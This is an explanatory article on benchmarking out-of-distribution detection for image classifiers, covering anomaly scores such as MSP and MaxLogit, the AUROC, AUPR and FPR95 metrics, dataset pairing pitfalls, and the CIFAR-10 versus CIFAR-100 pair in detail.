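# Image datasets with disjoint classes as out-of-distribution benchmarks: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-O, ImageNet-22K and Species

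## How out-of-distribution detection works and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not belong with the data a machine learning model was trained on. For image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, researchers commonly measure it with two labelled image datasets whose classes do not overlap. They train the classifier on the first dataset and check whether a detector flags the pictures in the second. The best-known pairs are CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K with ImageNet-O, and ImageNet-22K with Species, a collection of wildlife photographs.

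A classifier needs a detector because it assigns one of its classes to every image, including images that belong to none of them. The network computes a number, called a logit, for each class and answers with the class whose logit is largest. Some logit is always the largest, so the network always gives an answer. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. Nothing in the classifier's design prevents it from labelling the face as a dish. Most models learn under what the paper calls the closed-world assumption, that test data come from the same distribution as the training data, under which an answer of "none of these" would have no use.

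A network's confidence is not a reliable sign that an input resembles its training data. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it classified the noise as digits with an average confidence of 91%. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) argue that retraining a network with an extra class for "everything else" is intractable, because the supply of possible examples is unlimited.

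A separate detector allows the system to withhold its answer and pass the image to a person. The safety reason for this is clearest in medicine and driving, where a confident wrong answer can injure someone before anyone notices the error. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) adds that a detector must catch most hazards while raising few false alarms, because too many false alarms cause alarm fatigue in operators.

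### Two ways in which an image can differ

An image is in-distribution (ID) when it belongs to one of the classes the classifier was trained on and comes from the same data source as the training images. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) when its class, its source, or both differ from those in training.

Suppose a classifier is trained on daylight photographs of ten kinds of animal, including dogs but not foxes. A photograph of a dog on a lawn at noon is in-distribution (ID). Taking the photograph at dusk, smearing the lens or turning the picture into a watercolour produces covariate shift, because the image looks different but still shows a dog. Replacing the dog with a fox, with the same lawn, light and camera, produces semantic shift, because the image looks much the same but its correct label is no longer one of the ten classes. A watercolour of the fox has both kinds of shift.

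Formal definitions of covariate and semantic shift use the joint distribution P(X, Y) of images X and classes Y. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images, P(X), that leaves unchanged P(Y | X), the probability of each class given an image. It defines semantic shift as the appearance of classes absent from training. Yang and colleagues point out that a shift in P(Y) also shifts P(X), because new classes come with new images.

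*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) first defines semantic shift as a change in P(Y | X) with P(X) unchanged. This does not fit the fox, because the training data held no pictures of foxes. The paper's second formulation works better. It divides an image's attributes into those that fix its class (for the dog, perhaps the shape of the muzzle) and those that can vary without changing the class, such as the light. Semantic shift is a change in the distribution of the class-fixing attributes, and covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the others. An image can show either shift or both. For a driving system that has learned to recognise cars by day, the paper gives a bicycle as an example of semantic shift and nightfall as an example of covariate shift.

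Whether a detector should flag covariate shift depends on the use. Yang and colleagues report that most research aims to detect only semantic shift, on the view that a good classifier should still recognise a dog photographed at dusk. They allow exceptions such as medical image classifiers, where designers may want the system to reject any image that departs from the training data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied the mainstream view in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a software platform and benchmark for comparing detectors. In what they call the full-spectrum setting, corrupted or restyled images of known classes count as ID, and the detector should accept them. Nearly all the methods they tested did markedly worse in this setting than in the standard one, which suggests that detectors built to find new classes also react to changes of style.

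In benchmarks that pair two datasets, an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if its class is not among the training classes. The second dataset in each pair supplies these images, called outliers.

### From logits to an anomaly score

A detector assigns each image a number called the anomaly score. A higher score means the image is more likely to be OOD. The system flags images that score above a threshold and keeps the classifier's answer for the rest. The simplest scores need no extra training because they reuse quantities the classifier already computes.

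Write f₁(x), …, f_K(x) for the logits that a classifier with K classes computes for an image x. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The largest of these numbers is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, which practitioners read as the classifier's confidence in its top class. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed its negative as a baseline anomaly score:

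$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k \, p_k(x)$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel knew that the softmax turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability, because the exponential function grows so fast. With two classes, a gap of 1 between the logits gives the leader 73%, a gap of 3 gives it 95%, and a gap of 5 gives it more than 99%. The baseline can still work because it only requires confidence to be generally higher on in-distribution images than on others. When Hendrycks and Gimpel showed photographs of scenes to a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are all animals or vehicles, its mean confidence was 72%. That is far too high as a probability, but it was far enough below the network's confidence on CIFAR-10's test images to separate most scenes from them.

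The other score that recurs in this literature skips the softmax. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, take the negative of the largest logit and name the score MaxLogit:

$$s_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = -\max_k \, f_k(x)$$

The softmax discards the overall level of the logits. If one image has the logits 5, 2 and 1, and another has 3, 0 and −1, the gaps between the logits are the same, so the softmax gives the top class 94% in both cases and the images get the same MSP score. MaxLogit gives −5 for the first and −3 for the second, so it ranks the second as more anomalous. There is some evidence that the overall level carries information. Wang and colleagues found that an image's features, the numbers a network computes just before the logits, were larger in magnitude for ID images than for outliers. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues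 had a further reason for preferring MaxLogit, which concerns classifiers with very many similar classes and is discussed with the Species dataset.

Two other families of scores use distances between feature vectors. The Mahalanobis score is the distance from the new image to the nearest average feature vector of a training class, with each direction rescaled by how widely the training images spread along it. A nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the closest training image or, more often, to the k-th closest.

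Another approach is to change the classifier itself. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, collect a large auxiliary set of outliers, disjoint from the test outliers, and fine-tune the network so that its softmax output on them is close to uniform (10% per class if there are ten classes). In their image experiments, the loss term for this has half the weight of the ordinary classification loss. The method partly addresses Liang and colleagues' objection, since the auxiliary images need not resemble the outliers encountered later. However, Wang and colleagues attribute much of its success on small benchmarks to such a resemblance.

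### AUROC, AUPR and FPR95

Plain accuracy is a bad measure of a detector. If 99 test images in 100 are ID, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Researchers therefore compare the anomaly scores of ID images with those of OOD images, and report the classifier's accuracy on its own classes separately.

The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of outliers that the detector flags against the share of ID images that it flags by mistake, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ID image. A detector that guesses at random scores 50%, and a perfect one scores 100%.

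If four ID images have anomaly scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three outliers have scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, there are 4 × 3 = 12 pairs of one ID image and one outlier. The outliers at 0.4 and 0.5 each score higher than three of the ID images, and the outlier at 0.9 scores higher than all four. The outlier therefore has the higher score in 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 of the 12 pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 83%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale, which they call debatable, on which 80% to 90% is "good" and anything below 60% is a fail.

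Wang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and averaged its detection scores over six outlier sets of street numbers, textures and scenes. MSP reached 93.4% and MaxLogit 94.4%, so the choice between the two matters little at this scale. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on a different and broader selection of outliers. Its MSP score averaged 89.3%, and Outlier Exposure raised that to 97.8%.

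AUROC does not depend on how many outliers the test contains. If every ID image in the example appeared ten times, 100 pairs out of 120 would be in the right order, and the figure would still be 83%. This makes results easier to compare, but it also hides a problem that matters to an operator, because when outliers are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

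The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on the mix of outliers and ID images in the test set, even when the detector's scores stay the same. Precision is the share of flagged images that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags. If a detector flags images at random, its precision equals the outliers' share of the test set, however many it flags. This share is therefore the chance level of AUPR, which is 43% for three outliers among seven images. The detector in the example does better. Going down the ranking from the most anomalous image, its precision is 1/1 at the first outlier, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The average of these values, a common way to compute the area, is 81%. With ten copies of each ID image, the values become 1/1, 2/12 and 3/13, the average drops to 47%, and the chance level drops to 7%.

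The same effect makes AUPR figures from different papers hard to compare. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a CIFAR-100 classifier against scenes in a mix where outliers made up 73% of the images, and reported an AUPR of 96%. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used one outlier for every five ID images, which puts chance at about 17%, and the MSP score of their CIFAR-100 classifier averaged an AUPR of 30.1%. Part of the gap is due to their harder outliers (the AUROC was 73%, against 91% in the earlier test), but a detector with an AUPR of 30% in the earlier mix would have to rank images worse than chance. AUPR also depends on which class is treated as positive. For CIFAR-10 against scenes, Hendrycks and Gimpel give a chance level of 67% with the outliers as positives and 33% with the ID images as positives.

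FPR95 is a detector's false positive rate at the threshold where its true positive rate is 95%. Two definitions are in use, which measure different things. Liang and colleagues count ID images as the positives. They set the threshold so that 95% of ID images pass, and report the share of outliers that also pass. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses this definition. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich count outliers as the positives. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of outliers, and report the share of ID images that it wrongly flags.

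The two definitions can give very different results, as the seven images from before show if we round 95% up to 100%. Letting all four ID images pass requires a threshold just above 0.6, which also lets through two of the three outliers, or 67%. Catching all three outliers requires a threshold just below 0.4, which falsely flags one of the four ID images, or 25%. Lower is better under both definitions, so a reader can easily mix them up without noticing. Zhang and colleagues add to the confusion in *OpenOOD v1.5* by treating outliers as the positives and describing the measure as the false positive rate at a true negative rate of 95%. Read literally, that is 5% for every detector, because those two rates always add up to 100%.

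From here on, FPR95 means the share of outliers classified as in-distribution (ID) when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. Random guessing gives 95%, and lower is better.

A detector can have a good AUROC but a very poor FPR95. Liang and colleagues applied the MSP baseline to a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested it against images of uniform random noise. The AUROC was 84.1%, yet 98.2% of the noise images were accepted as ID at the 95% threshold, which is worse than random guessing. Most ID images got lower anomaly scores than the noise, but the least certain ones scored higher, and the threshold must be high enough to accept 95% of all ID images.

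ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, divides the logits by a large constant before the softmax and changes the pixels slightly to raise the top probability. On one network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against cropped images from a small subset of ImageNet, it cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. But Liang and colleagues chose the constant and the size of the pixel change separately for each outlier set, using 1,000 held-out images from that same set. Zhang and colleagues regard tuning on the test outliers as a basic error that makes results too optimistic, since a deployed system will meet outliers that nobody has collected in advance. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images appears not to matter. Even if that is true of ODIN, it does not justify tuning other methods on the test outliers, and it is sounder to tune on outliers from classes that do not occur in the test.

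### Where the images come from

The three dataset pairs draw on a few large collections. One is 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of 32×32-pixel colour images from the web. Both CIFAR datasets contain images from it, so Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich had to remove those images before using the rest as auxiliary outliers.

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English. Each WordNet entry, or synset, groups words that share one meaning, such as "car" and "automobile", and is linked to broader and narrower entries. A golden retriever is a kind of retriever, which is a kind of sporting dog, and so on up to dog and animal. The full ImageNet has nearly 22,000 classes and is called ImageNet-22K or ImageNet-21K, while ImageNet-1K is the 1,000-class subset used to train most standard classifiers. Because the full set includes entries from several levels of the hierarchy,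 two classes with different names can cover some of the same objects.

iNaturalist is a website that holds photographs of plants, animals and other organisms, filed by species. Large as it is, Hendrycks and colleagues note in their work on Species that it has no images for over half of all known species, so that even a model trained on the whole site would still meet unfamiliar ones.

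## Why two databases with disjoint classes make a test

To test a detector, a researcher needs images for which the correct answer, ID or OOD, is known in advance. Judging images one at a time would be slow, and people would disagree about the unclear ones. Pairing two existing databases avoids this work, because the researcher knows which database each image came from. The procedure has four steps:

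1. Choose a labelled database A and a second database B whose classes do not occur in A.
2. Train a classifier on A's training images. B plays no part in training or in the choice of settings.
3. Compute an anomaly score for every image in A's test set and every image in B.
4. Count every image from A as ID and every image from B as OOD, and compute AUROC or another measure from the two lists of scores.

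The ID images in step 3 must be ones the classifier was not trained on, because networks tend to be more confident on their training images. Otherwise, a detector could do well by separating training images from new ones, regardless of what the images show.

Step 4 uses the database an image came from as a stand-in for whether the image shows an unfamiliar kind of object. This stand-in is accurate only under certain assumptions.

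### What the test assumes

The classes of B must not overlap with those of A, even if their names differ. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, point out that Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet that researchers often pair with CIFAR-10, contains species of dogs, cats, frogs and birds, all of which are CIFAR-10 classes.

The images in B also must not show objects from A's classes, whatever their own labels. When Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, built a new outlier set for CIFAR-10 from 30 ImageNet classes, they left out airliners, ambulances and schooners, which fall under CIFAR-10's classes for aeroplanes, cars, trucks and ships. They also left out parking meters, presumably because photographs of them often include cars. Outlier sets for ImageNet-1K break this assumption more often, as a later section describes.

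Finally, the two databases must differ only in class. If A's photographs are sharp and B's are blurred, a detector can tell them apart by sharpness instead of by what they show.

Shared classes and stray objects make a good detector look worse than it is. Suppose that a tenth of B's images show objects from A's classes. A detector that ranks every true outlier above every ID image, and scores the remaining tenth like ordinary ID images, gets an AUROC of 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%, although it has made no mistake. A difference other than class makes a poor detector look good. If every image in B were blurrier than every image in A, a detector that responded only to blur could score 100%.

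Even when a pair meets all these conditions, using it as a test assumes that the goal of detection is to find new classes, which some researchers dispute.

### The first pairs and why they were easy

The protocol comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline paper. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits that paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". According to the survey, earlier work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers often used low-quality or proprietary data, so reusing existing datasets made evaluation easier.

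Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a classifier of handwritten digits on outliers from handwritten characters, typeface characters, greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures and random noise. They tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on noise and a dataset of 397 kinds of scene, resizing images where necessary. The MSP score reached an AUROC of 95% on the scenes and 97% on Gaussian noise. One of their language experiments suggested that outliers are harder to detect when they resemble the training data. For a program trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text, MSP reached 80% on tweets but only 61% on weblogs, which are closer to newspapers in style.

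Other researchers soon added outlier sets. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) used photographed house numbers from SVHN, scenes from LSUN, ImageNet pictures and noise. Ahmed and Courville object that low-level image statistics are enough to separate CIFAR-10 from noise, scenes or numbers. For example, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values in a photograph but are unrelated in noise.

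Tack and colleagues put a number on this objection with an anomaly score that uses no neural network. It starts from the total variation of an image, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixel values:

$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}} \left(x^{(i)} - x^{(j)}\right)^2$$

A row of pixels with the values 10, 12, 11 and 13 has a total variation of 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. A noisy row with the values 10, 40, 5 and 35 has 900 + 1,225 + 900 = 3,025. The anomaly score is the distance between an image's total variation and the average over the M training images:

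$$s_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \left|\mathrm{TV}(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{TV}(x_m)\right|$$

An image therefore gets a high score if it is much rougher or smoother than the average CIFAR-10 image. The table compares this score with the MSP score of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that Tack and colleagues trained.

| Outlier set for CIFAR-10 | AUROC of the smoothness score | AUROC of the classifier's MSP score |
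|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 85.9% | 88.6% |
| LSUN, as first released | 95.7% | 90.7% |
| ImageNet, as first released | 90.5% | 88.3% |
| LSUN, resized correctly | 44.1% | 87.5% |
| ImageNet, resized correctly | 52.8% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% | 85.8% |

On the small versions of LSUN and ImageNet that Liang and colleagues released with ODIN, a score based on an image's smoothness detected out-of-distribution images better than a trained classifier did. Tack and colleagues traced this result to a faulty resizing operation that had left artificial noise in the images. When they made new versions with correct resizing, the smoothness score did about as well as chance.

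The classifier's MSP score fell by only one to three points on the new versions, so it had not depended much on the noise. Scores for other methods fell further. A detector that learns by predicting how far an image has been rotated dropped from 89.2% to 77.7% on LSUN. The LSUN comparison is cleaner than the ImageNet one because the new ImageNet set also uses a different selection of classes.

### Generative models and house numbers

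SVHN has no such fault, but its ordinary pixel statistics differ enough from CIFAR-10's to produce strange results. The clearest case involves generative models, which learn the distribution of the training images, P(X), and can compute a likelihood for any new image. A natural way to detect out-of-distribution images is to flag those with low likelihood.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and found that it gave images of house numbers, from the SVHN dataset, a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. They report likelihood in bits per dimension, where a dimension is one colour value of one pixel and a lower figure means a more likely image. CIFAR-10's test images averaged 3.46 and SVHN's 2.39. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 colour values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per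 image. Two other kinds of generative model gave the same result, and averaging five copies of Glow did not correct it. A Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than SVHN images.

Their explanation is that the two datasets have nearly the same average pixel values, but SVHN's values vary less around that average. For a simplified version of Glow, they approximate log-likelihood by a second-order expansion around the shared average. The first-order term then vanishes, and the difference depends only on the curvature of the model's log-likelihood and the difference in variance:

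$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR-10}}[\log p(x)] \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in the three colour channels. The α terms depend on the model's weights, and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian distribution from which the model builds its images. Because the weights enter only as squares, the right-hand side cannot be negative, whatever the model has learned. Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude, but it correctly predicted that fading an image towards grey would raise its likelihood in their experiments.

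Tack and colleagues list results for two generative models that use likelihood as the detection score. Both have an AUROC of 8.3% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Reversing the sign of the score would raise this to 91.7% without making the detector any better at recognising objects. On CIFAR-100 the same two models score 52.6% and 58.2%, close to chance. Correcting for the complexity of each image raises their scores to 92.9% and 95.0% on SVHN, but only to 53.5% and 73.6% on CIFAR-100. A high score on SVHN is therefore weak evidence that a detector can find new kinds of object.

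### Near and far outliers

Choosing databases that are alike in everything but class removes these cues. Images from the same source vary in the same way in camera, lighting and compression. If the two sets also have the same format, there is no need to shrink one with an operation that was not applied to the other. The type of subject also matters, because a detector can separate close-ups of single objects from views of whole rooms without identifying the objects. The smoothness score's 52.1% on CIFAR-100 shows the effect of matching, at least for smoothness.

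Databases matched like this are "near-duplicates" in the sense that they resemble each other as collections. They should not share any photographs, because the test would count a shared photograph as both ID and OOD.

Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call outliers near-OOD when they are meaningfully similar to the training data and far-OOD when they are unrelated to it. They consider near-OOD the more common problem in practice. For example, a medical system will often encounter patients with unusual combinations of diseases but seldom receive images from a completely broken sensor.

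To place a pair on this scale, they propose the confusion log probability, or CLP. It measures how often a classifier mistakes outliers for ID classes even after training on both. The researcher first merges the two databases and trains several classifiers on all the classes together. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Winkens and colleagues trained five networks on 110 classes. For a new image x, they average the probability that the N networks give to each class k:

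$$c_k(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{p}^{\,j}(\hat{y}=k \mid x)$$

They then add up these averages over the ID classes, take the mean over a set D of test outliers, and take the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{CLP}(D) = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\ \sum_{k\in C_{\text{in}}} c_k(x)\right)$$

Here C_in is the set of ID classes. Suppose the networks assign CIFAR-10's classes combined probabilities of 20%, 10% and 15% for three pictures of leopards. The mean is 15%, and its natural logarithm is about −1.9. The highest possible value is 0, which occurs when the networks assign all the probability to ID classes for every outlier. Values closer to 0 mean nearer outliers.

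CLP can describe a whole outlier set or a single class in it. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the CIFAR-100 leopard class has a CLP of −1.93, because CIFAR-10 contains cats and dogs. The oak tree class, which resembles nothing in CIFAR-10, has a CLP of −5.34. The next table gives the lowest and highest class values for three pairs. It also gives the AUROC of a distance-based score similar to the Mahalanobis score, before and after Winkens and colleagues changed how the network was trained.

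| Training set | Outlier set | CLP of the outlier classes | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, changed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 (near) | 63.9% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 (near and far) | 81.1% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | −12.1 to −7.6 (far) | 96.7% | 99.5% |

If the logarithms are natural, the networks gave CIFAR-10's classes an average probability of at most 0.05% on any class of house numbers. For CIFAR-100, the figure ranges from 0.06% for the farthest class to 45% for the nearest.

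Training changed in two ways. Contrastive training teaches a network to give similar features to altered versions of one image and different features to different images, even within a class. Label smoothing softens the target probabilities so that training pushes the logits less toward extremes. Together they added 14.4 points on the nearest pair but only 2.8 on SVHN, where there was little room for improvement.

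Two methods can also rank in the opposite order on far pairs and near pairs. Winkens and colleagues list results for a detector based on Gram matrices, which record how a network's features vary together. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, it scores 99.5% on outliers from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, compared with 89.9% for MSP. On CIFAR-100 outliers it scores 79.0%, compared with 86.4% for MSP. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the scores are 67.9% and 77.1%. Someone who tested only on SVHN would choose the Gram matrix method, even though it did worse than MSP on outliers that resemble the training data.

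CLP improves on two older measures of difficulty that Winkens and colleagues discuss. One compares the number of classes in training with the number in the test, which ignores what the classes look like. The other compares raw pixels, which identifies only nearly identical images. A low CLP means that the outliers are easy to tell apart from the training classes, but not necessarily because their classes differ. The networks train on both databases, so they can learn a resizing fault as readily as the shape of an oak tree, and either would lower the CLP. A researcher therefore still has to check whether class is the reason.

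CLP values from different papers also may not be comparable, because *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) computes CLP for one ID class at a time, whereas Winkens and colleagues add up the probabilities of all ID classes.

### Holding out classes from a single database

Taking the training classes and the outlier classes from one dataset is the surest way to match their sources. Researchers in open-set recognition, where a system must classify known classes and reject unknown ones, often train on some classes and use the rest as outliers. Ahmed and Courville recommend a version of this as the default test, in which the researcher removes one class from CIFAR-10, trains on the other nine, measures how well the detector finds the removed class, and repeats this for every class.

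This design controls the differences between sources far better than a pair of databases can. Every image went through the same collection and processing, so a detector has few cues other than class. Hendrycks and Gimpel had used such splits for text. MSP reached 75% with 15 newsgroup topics for training and 5 held out, but it reached 92% and 95% on two splits of news stories, so a test can be easy even when the classes share a source.

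Detection performance depends heavily on which class is missing. Tack and colleagues ran a more extreme version of the test, in which a detector trains on a single CIFAR-10 class and treats the other nine as outliers. After training on cats, it detected ships with an AUROC of 92.8% but dogs with only 67.0%. After training on dogs, it detected cats with an AUROC of 90.3%. Ahmed and Courville advise against this one-class version because a system meant to tell many objects apart will not be trained on only one. They also warn that any fixed split may favour some methods by accident, so they rotate the held-out class.

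Rotation, however, takes ten rounds of training for CIFAR-10 and would take a thousand for ImageNet-1K. Each round also produces a classifier that nobody would deploy, since it lacks a class for which labelled images exist. With a separate outlier set, researchers can instead download a standard classifier and test it.

The tests are also small when the classes are closely related. Ahmed and Courville assembled groups of similar ImageNet classes, including twelve kinds of hound, nine snakes and six spiders, because practical tasks such as spotting a new species require fine distinctions. The spider group has 7,800 training images and 300 test images. Holding out one kind of spider leaves about 6,500 images for training and 50 outliers for the test, so each outlier is 2% of the detection rate.

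CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 provide much of the control of a held-out split without this loss of scale. Their images come from the same source and are the same size, and a researcher can train on every class of one dataset and test on every class of the other.

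## CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100

The images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that researchers at MIT and New York University built over six months. They searched the web for every non-abstract English noun in WordNet, kept roughly the first 3,000 results for each, and shrank every picture to 32×32 pixels. The search words served as very unreliable labels. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) describes how Krizhevsky and his colleagues turned small parts of the collection into two sets with reliable labels. The sets are named after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funded the project.

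### Labelling the images

Paid students labelled the images. Each student took one class, looked through every image found under that word or a narrower WordNet term, such as "frigate" for the ship class, and rejected those that showed something else. Students kept an image if the class name was a likely answer to what the picture shows, if it looked like a photograph, and if it contained one prominent object of the class. Unusual viewpoints and partly hidden objects were acceptable if the student could still identify the object. The students were told that keeping a wrong image was a worse mistake than rejecting a right one. Krizhevsky and his colleagues then checked every label and deleted near-identical copies.

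| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 100, in 20 superclasses of five |
| Training images per class | 5,000 | 500 |
| Test images per class | 1,000 | 100 |
| Training and test images in all | 50,000 and 10,000 | 50,000 and 10,000 |

Krizhevsky reports that the method was identical for both sets, but his appendix notes an exception for the 14 CIFAR-100 classes with plural names, such as orchids and apples. For these, students were told not to reject pictures that showed several of the objects. CIFAR-100 also has landscape classes, such as forest and sea, whose images may have no single object. A detector could in principle use the number of objects as a cue. Some CIFAR-100 images may also come from outside Tiny Images. A file on the dataset's web page matches each CIFAR-100 image to its place in Tiny Images and reserves a code for images that are not in that collection.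 These differences between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are small compared with those between CIFAR-10 and SVHN or LSUN.

Krizhevsky writes that the two sets have no class in common and suggests that CIFAR-100 images could therefore serve as "negative examples" for CIFAR-10. His example is the pickup truck, which has its own class in CIFAR-100 but is excluded from both the automobile and truck classes in CIFAR-10. In *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the web page from which researchers download the images, he adds that "automobile" includes sedans and SUVs and that "truck" includes only big trucks. He made the suggestion about negative examples seven years before Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline paper, but did not test it because CIFAR-100 had only just been finished.

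The line between the two datasets is partly a convention. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, an SUV is ID and a pickup is OOD, although at 32×32 pixels they may differ by only a few pixels of cargo bed. Only the labels are disjoint, so some CIFAR-100 images still show CIFAR-10 objects. A later section describes how researchers relabelled these images.

The Next Web (2020) reported that MIT had removed the parent collection, Tiny Images, and asked researchers to delete their copies after The Register drew attention to its contents. The creators blamed the automatic use of WordNet nouns, which had brought in derogatory categories and offensive images. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 images were labelled with a racial slur. The two CIFAR sets remained in use, but researchers can no longer ethically draw more outliers from the same source. The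 creators also said that people can find it hard to recognise what a 32×32 picture shows. This is less of a problem for CIFAR because the students kept only images they could identify, but shrinking the images may still remove fine distinctions, such as that between a wolf and a husky.

### Close and distant classes

CIFAR-10 contains six kinds of animal (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse) and four kinds of vehicle (aeroplane, automobile, ship and truck). CIFAR-100 has 45 classes of animals other than people, ten of vehicles or machines (counting rockets and lawnmowers), and 45 of people, plants, household objects, buildings and landscapes.

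Some of the animals and vehicles are close neighbours of CIFAR-10 classes. Wolves and foxes look like dogs, leopards and tigers like cats, and a bus or a streetcar has much the same outline as a large truck. A wardrobe or an orchid resembles nothing in CIFAR-10. The usual AUROC merges all of these cases into one number. Because every CIFAR-100 class has the same number of test images, that number is exactly the average of a hundred separate AUROCs, one for each outlier class c:

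$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{c=1}^{100}\text{AUROC}_c$$

CIFAR-100's classes vary widely in how easily networks confuse them with CIFAR-10's. If the CLP values that Winkens and colleagues report use natural logarithms, networks trained on both datasets gave CIFAR-10's classes an average probability of about 14.5% on images of leopards and 0.5% on images of oak trees.

An average over all classes can hide where a detector improved. Suppose a detector scores 60% on the ten closest classes and 90% on the other ninety, which gives 87% overall. Raising the ten closest classes to 80% would bring the total to 89%, but so would raising the other ninety to just over 92%, with no progress on close classes such as wolves and pickups. A paper that reports a two-point gain on this pair doesn't show which of these happened unless it also reports results by class.

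The ID images are also a mixture of easy and hard images. An early classifier that Krizhevsky trained on CIFAR-10 often mistook cats for dogs but seldom mistook animals for vehicles, apart from the occasional bird that it classified as an aeroplane. These errors suggest that the classifier is least confident on animals, although they are not anomaly scores. Many of the closest outliers are also animals, so a blurry cat that could be a dog may get a higher MSP anomaly score than a clear picture of a wolf.

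MSP can also detect one close outlier and miss another. A pickup has features of both an automobile and a truck, so the classifier may split its probability between those two classes, and the lower top probability would then reveal the outlier. A wolf resembles only one CIFAR-10 class, so the classifier can put nearly all its probability on "dog", which makes MSP too high to flag the wolf as an outlier.

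### Why the two directions differ

Researchers train on either dataset and use the other as the outlier set, and detection is harder when CIFAR-100 is the training set. In the results that Winkens and colleagues list, switching the training set from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 lowers the AUROC of MSP from 86.4% to 77.1%, and that of their distance-based score with ordinary training by 17 points. These figures are not averaged with results on other outlier sets.

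This is partly because all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the outliers here, are animals or vehicles, and a CIFAR-100 classifier has learned 55 classes of that general kind. None of the ten is as easy to detect as CIFAR-100's oak tree, which raises the average when the datasets are swapped. The CLP ranges are consistent with this, with the farthest outlier class at −4.5 when the outliers come from CIFAR-10 and −7.4 when they come from CIFAR-100.

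The same ranges also show that nearness cannot be the whole explanation, since the closest outlier classes of all occur in the easier direction. (The comparison is rough. CIFAR-10 has ten times as many training images per class, and a network trained on the merged data may lean towards the larger classes when it is unsure, which would raise the CLP of CIFAR-100 outliers.)

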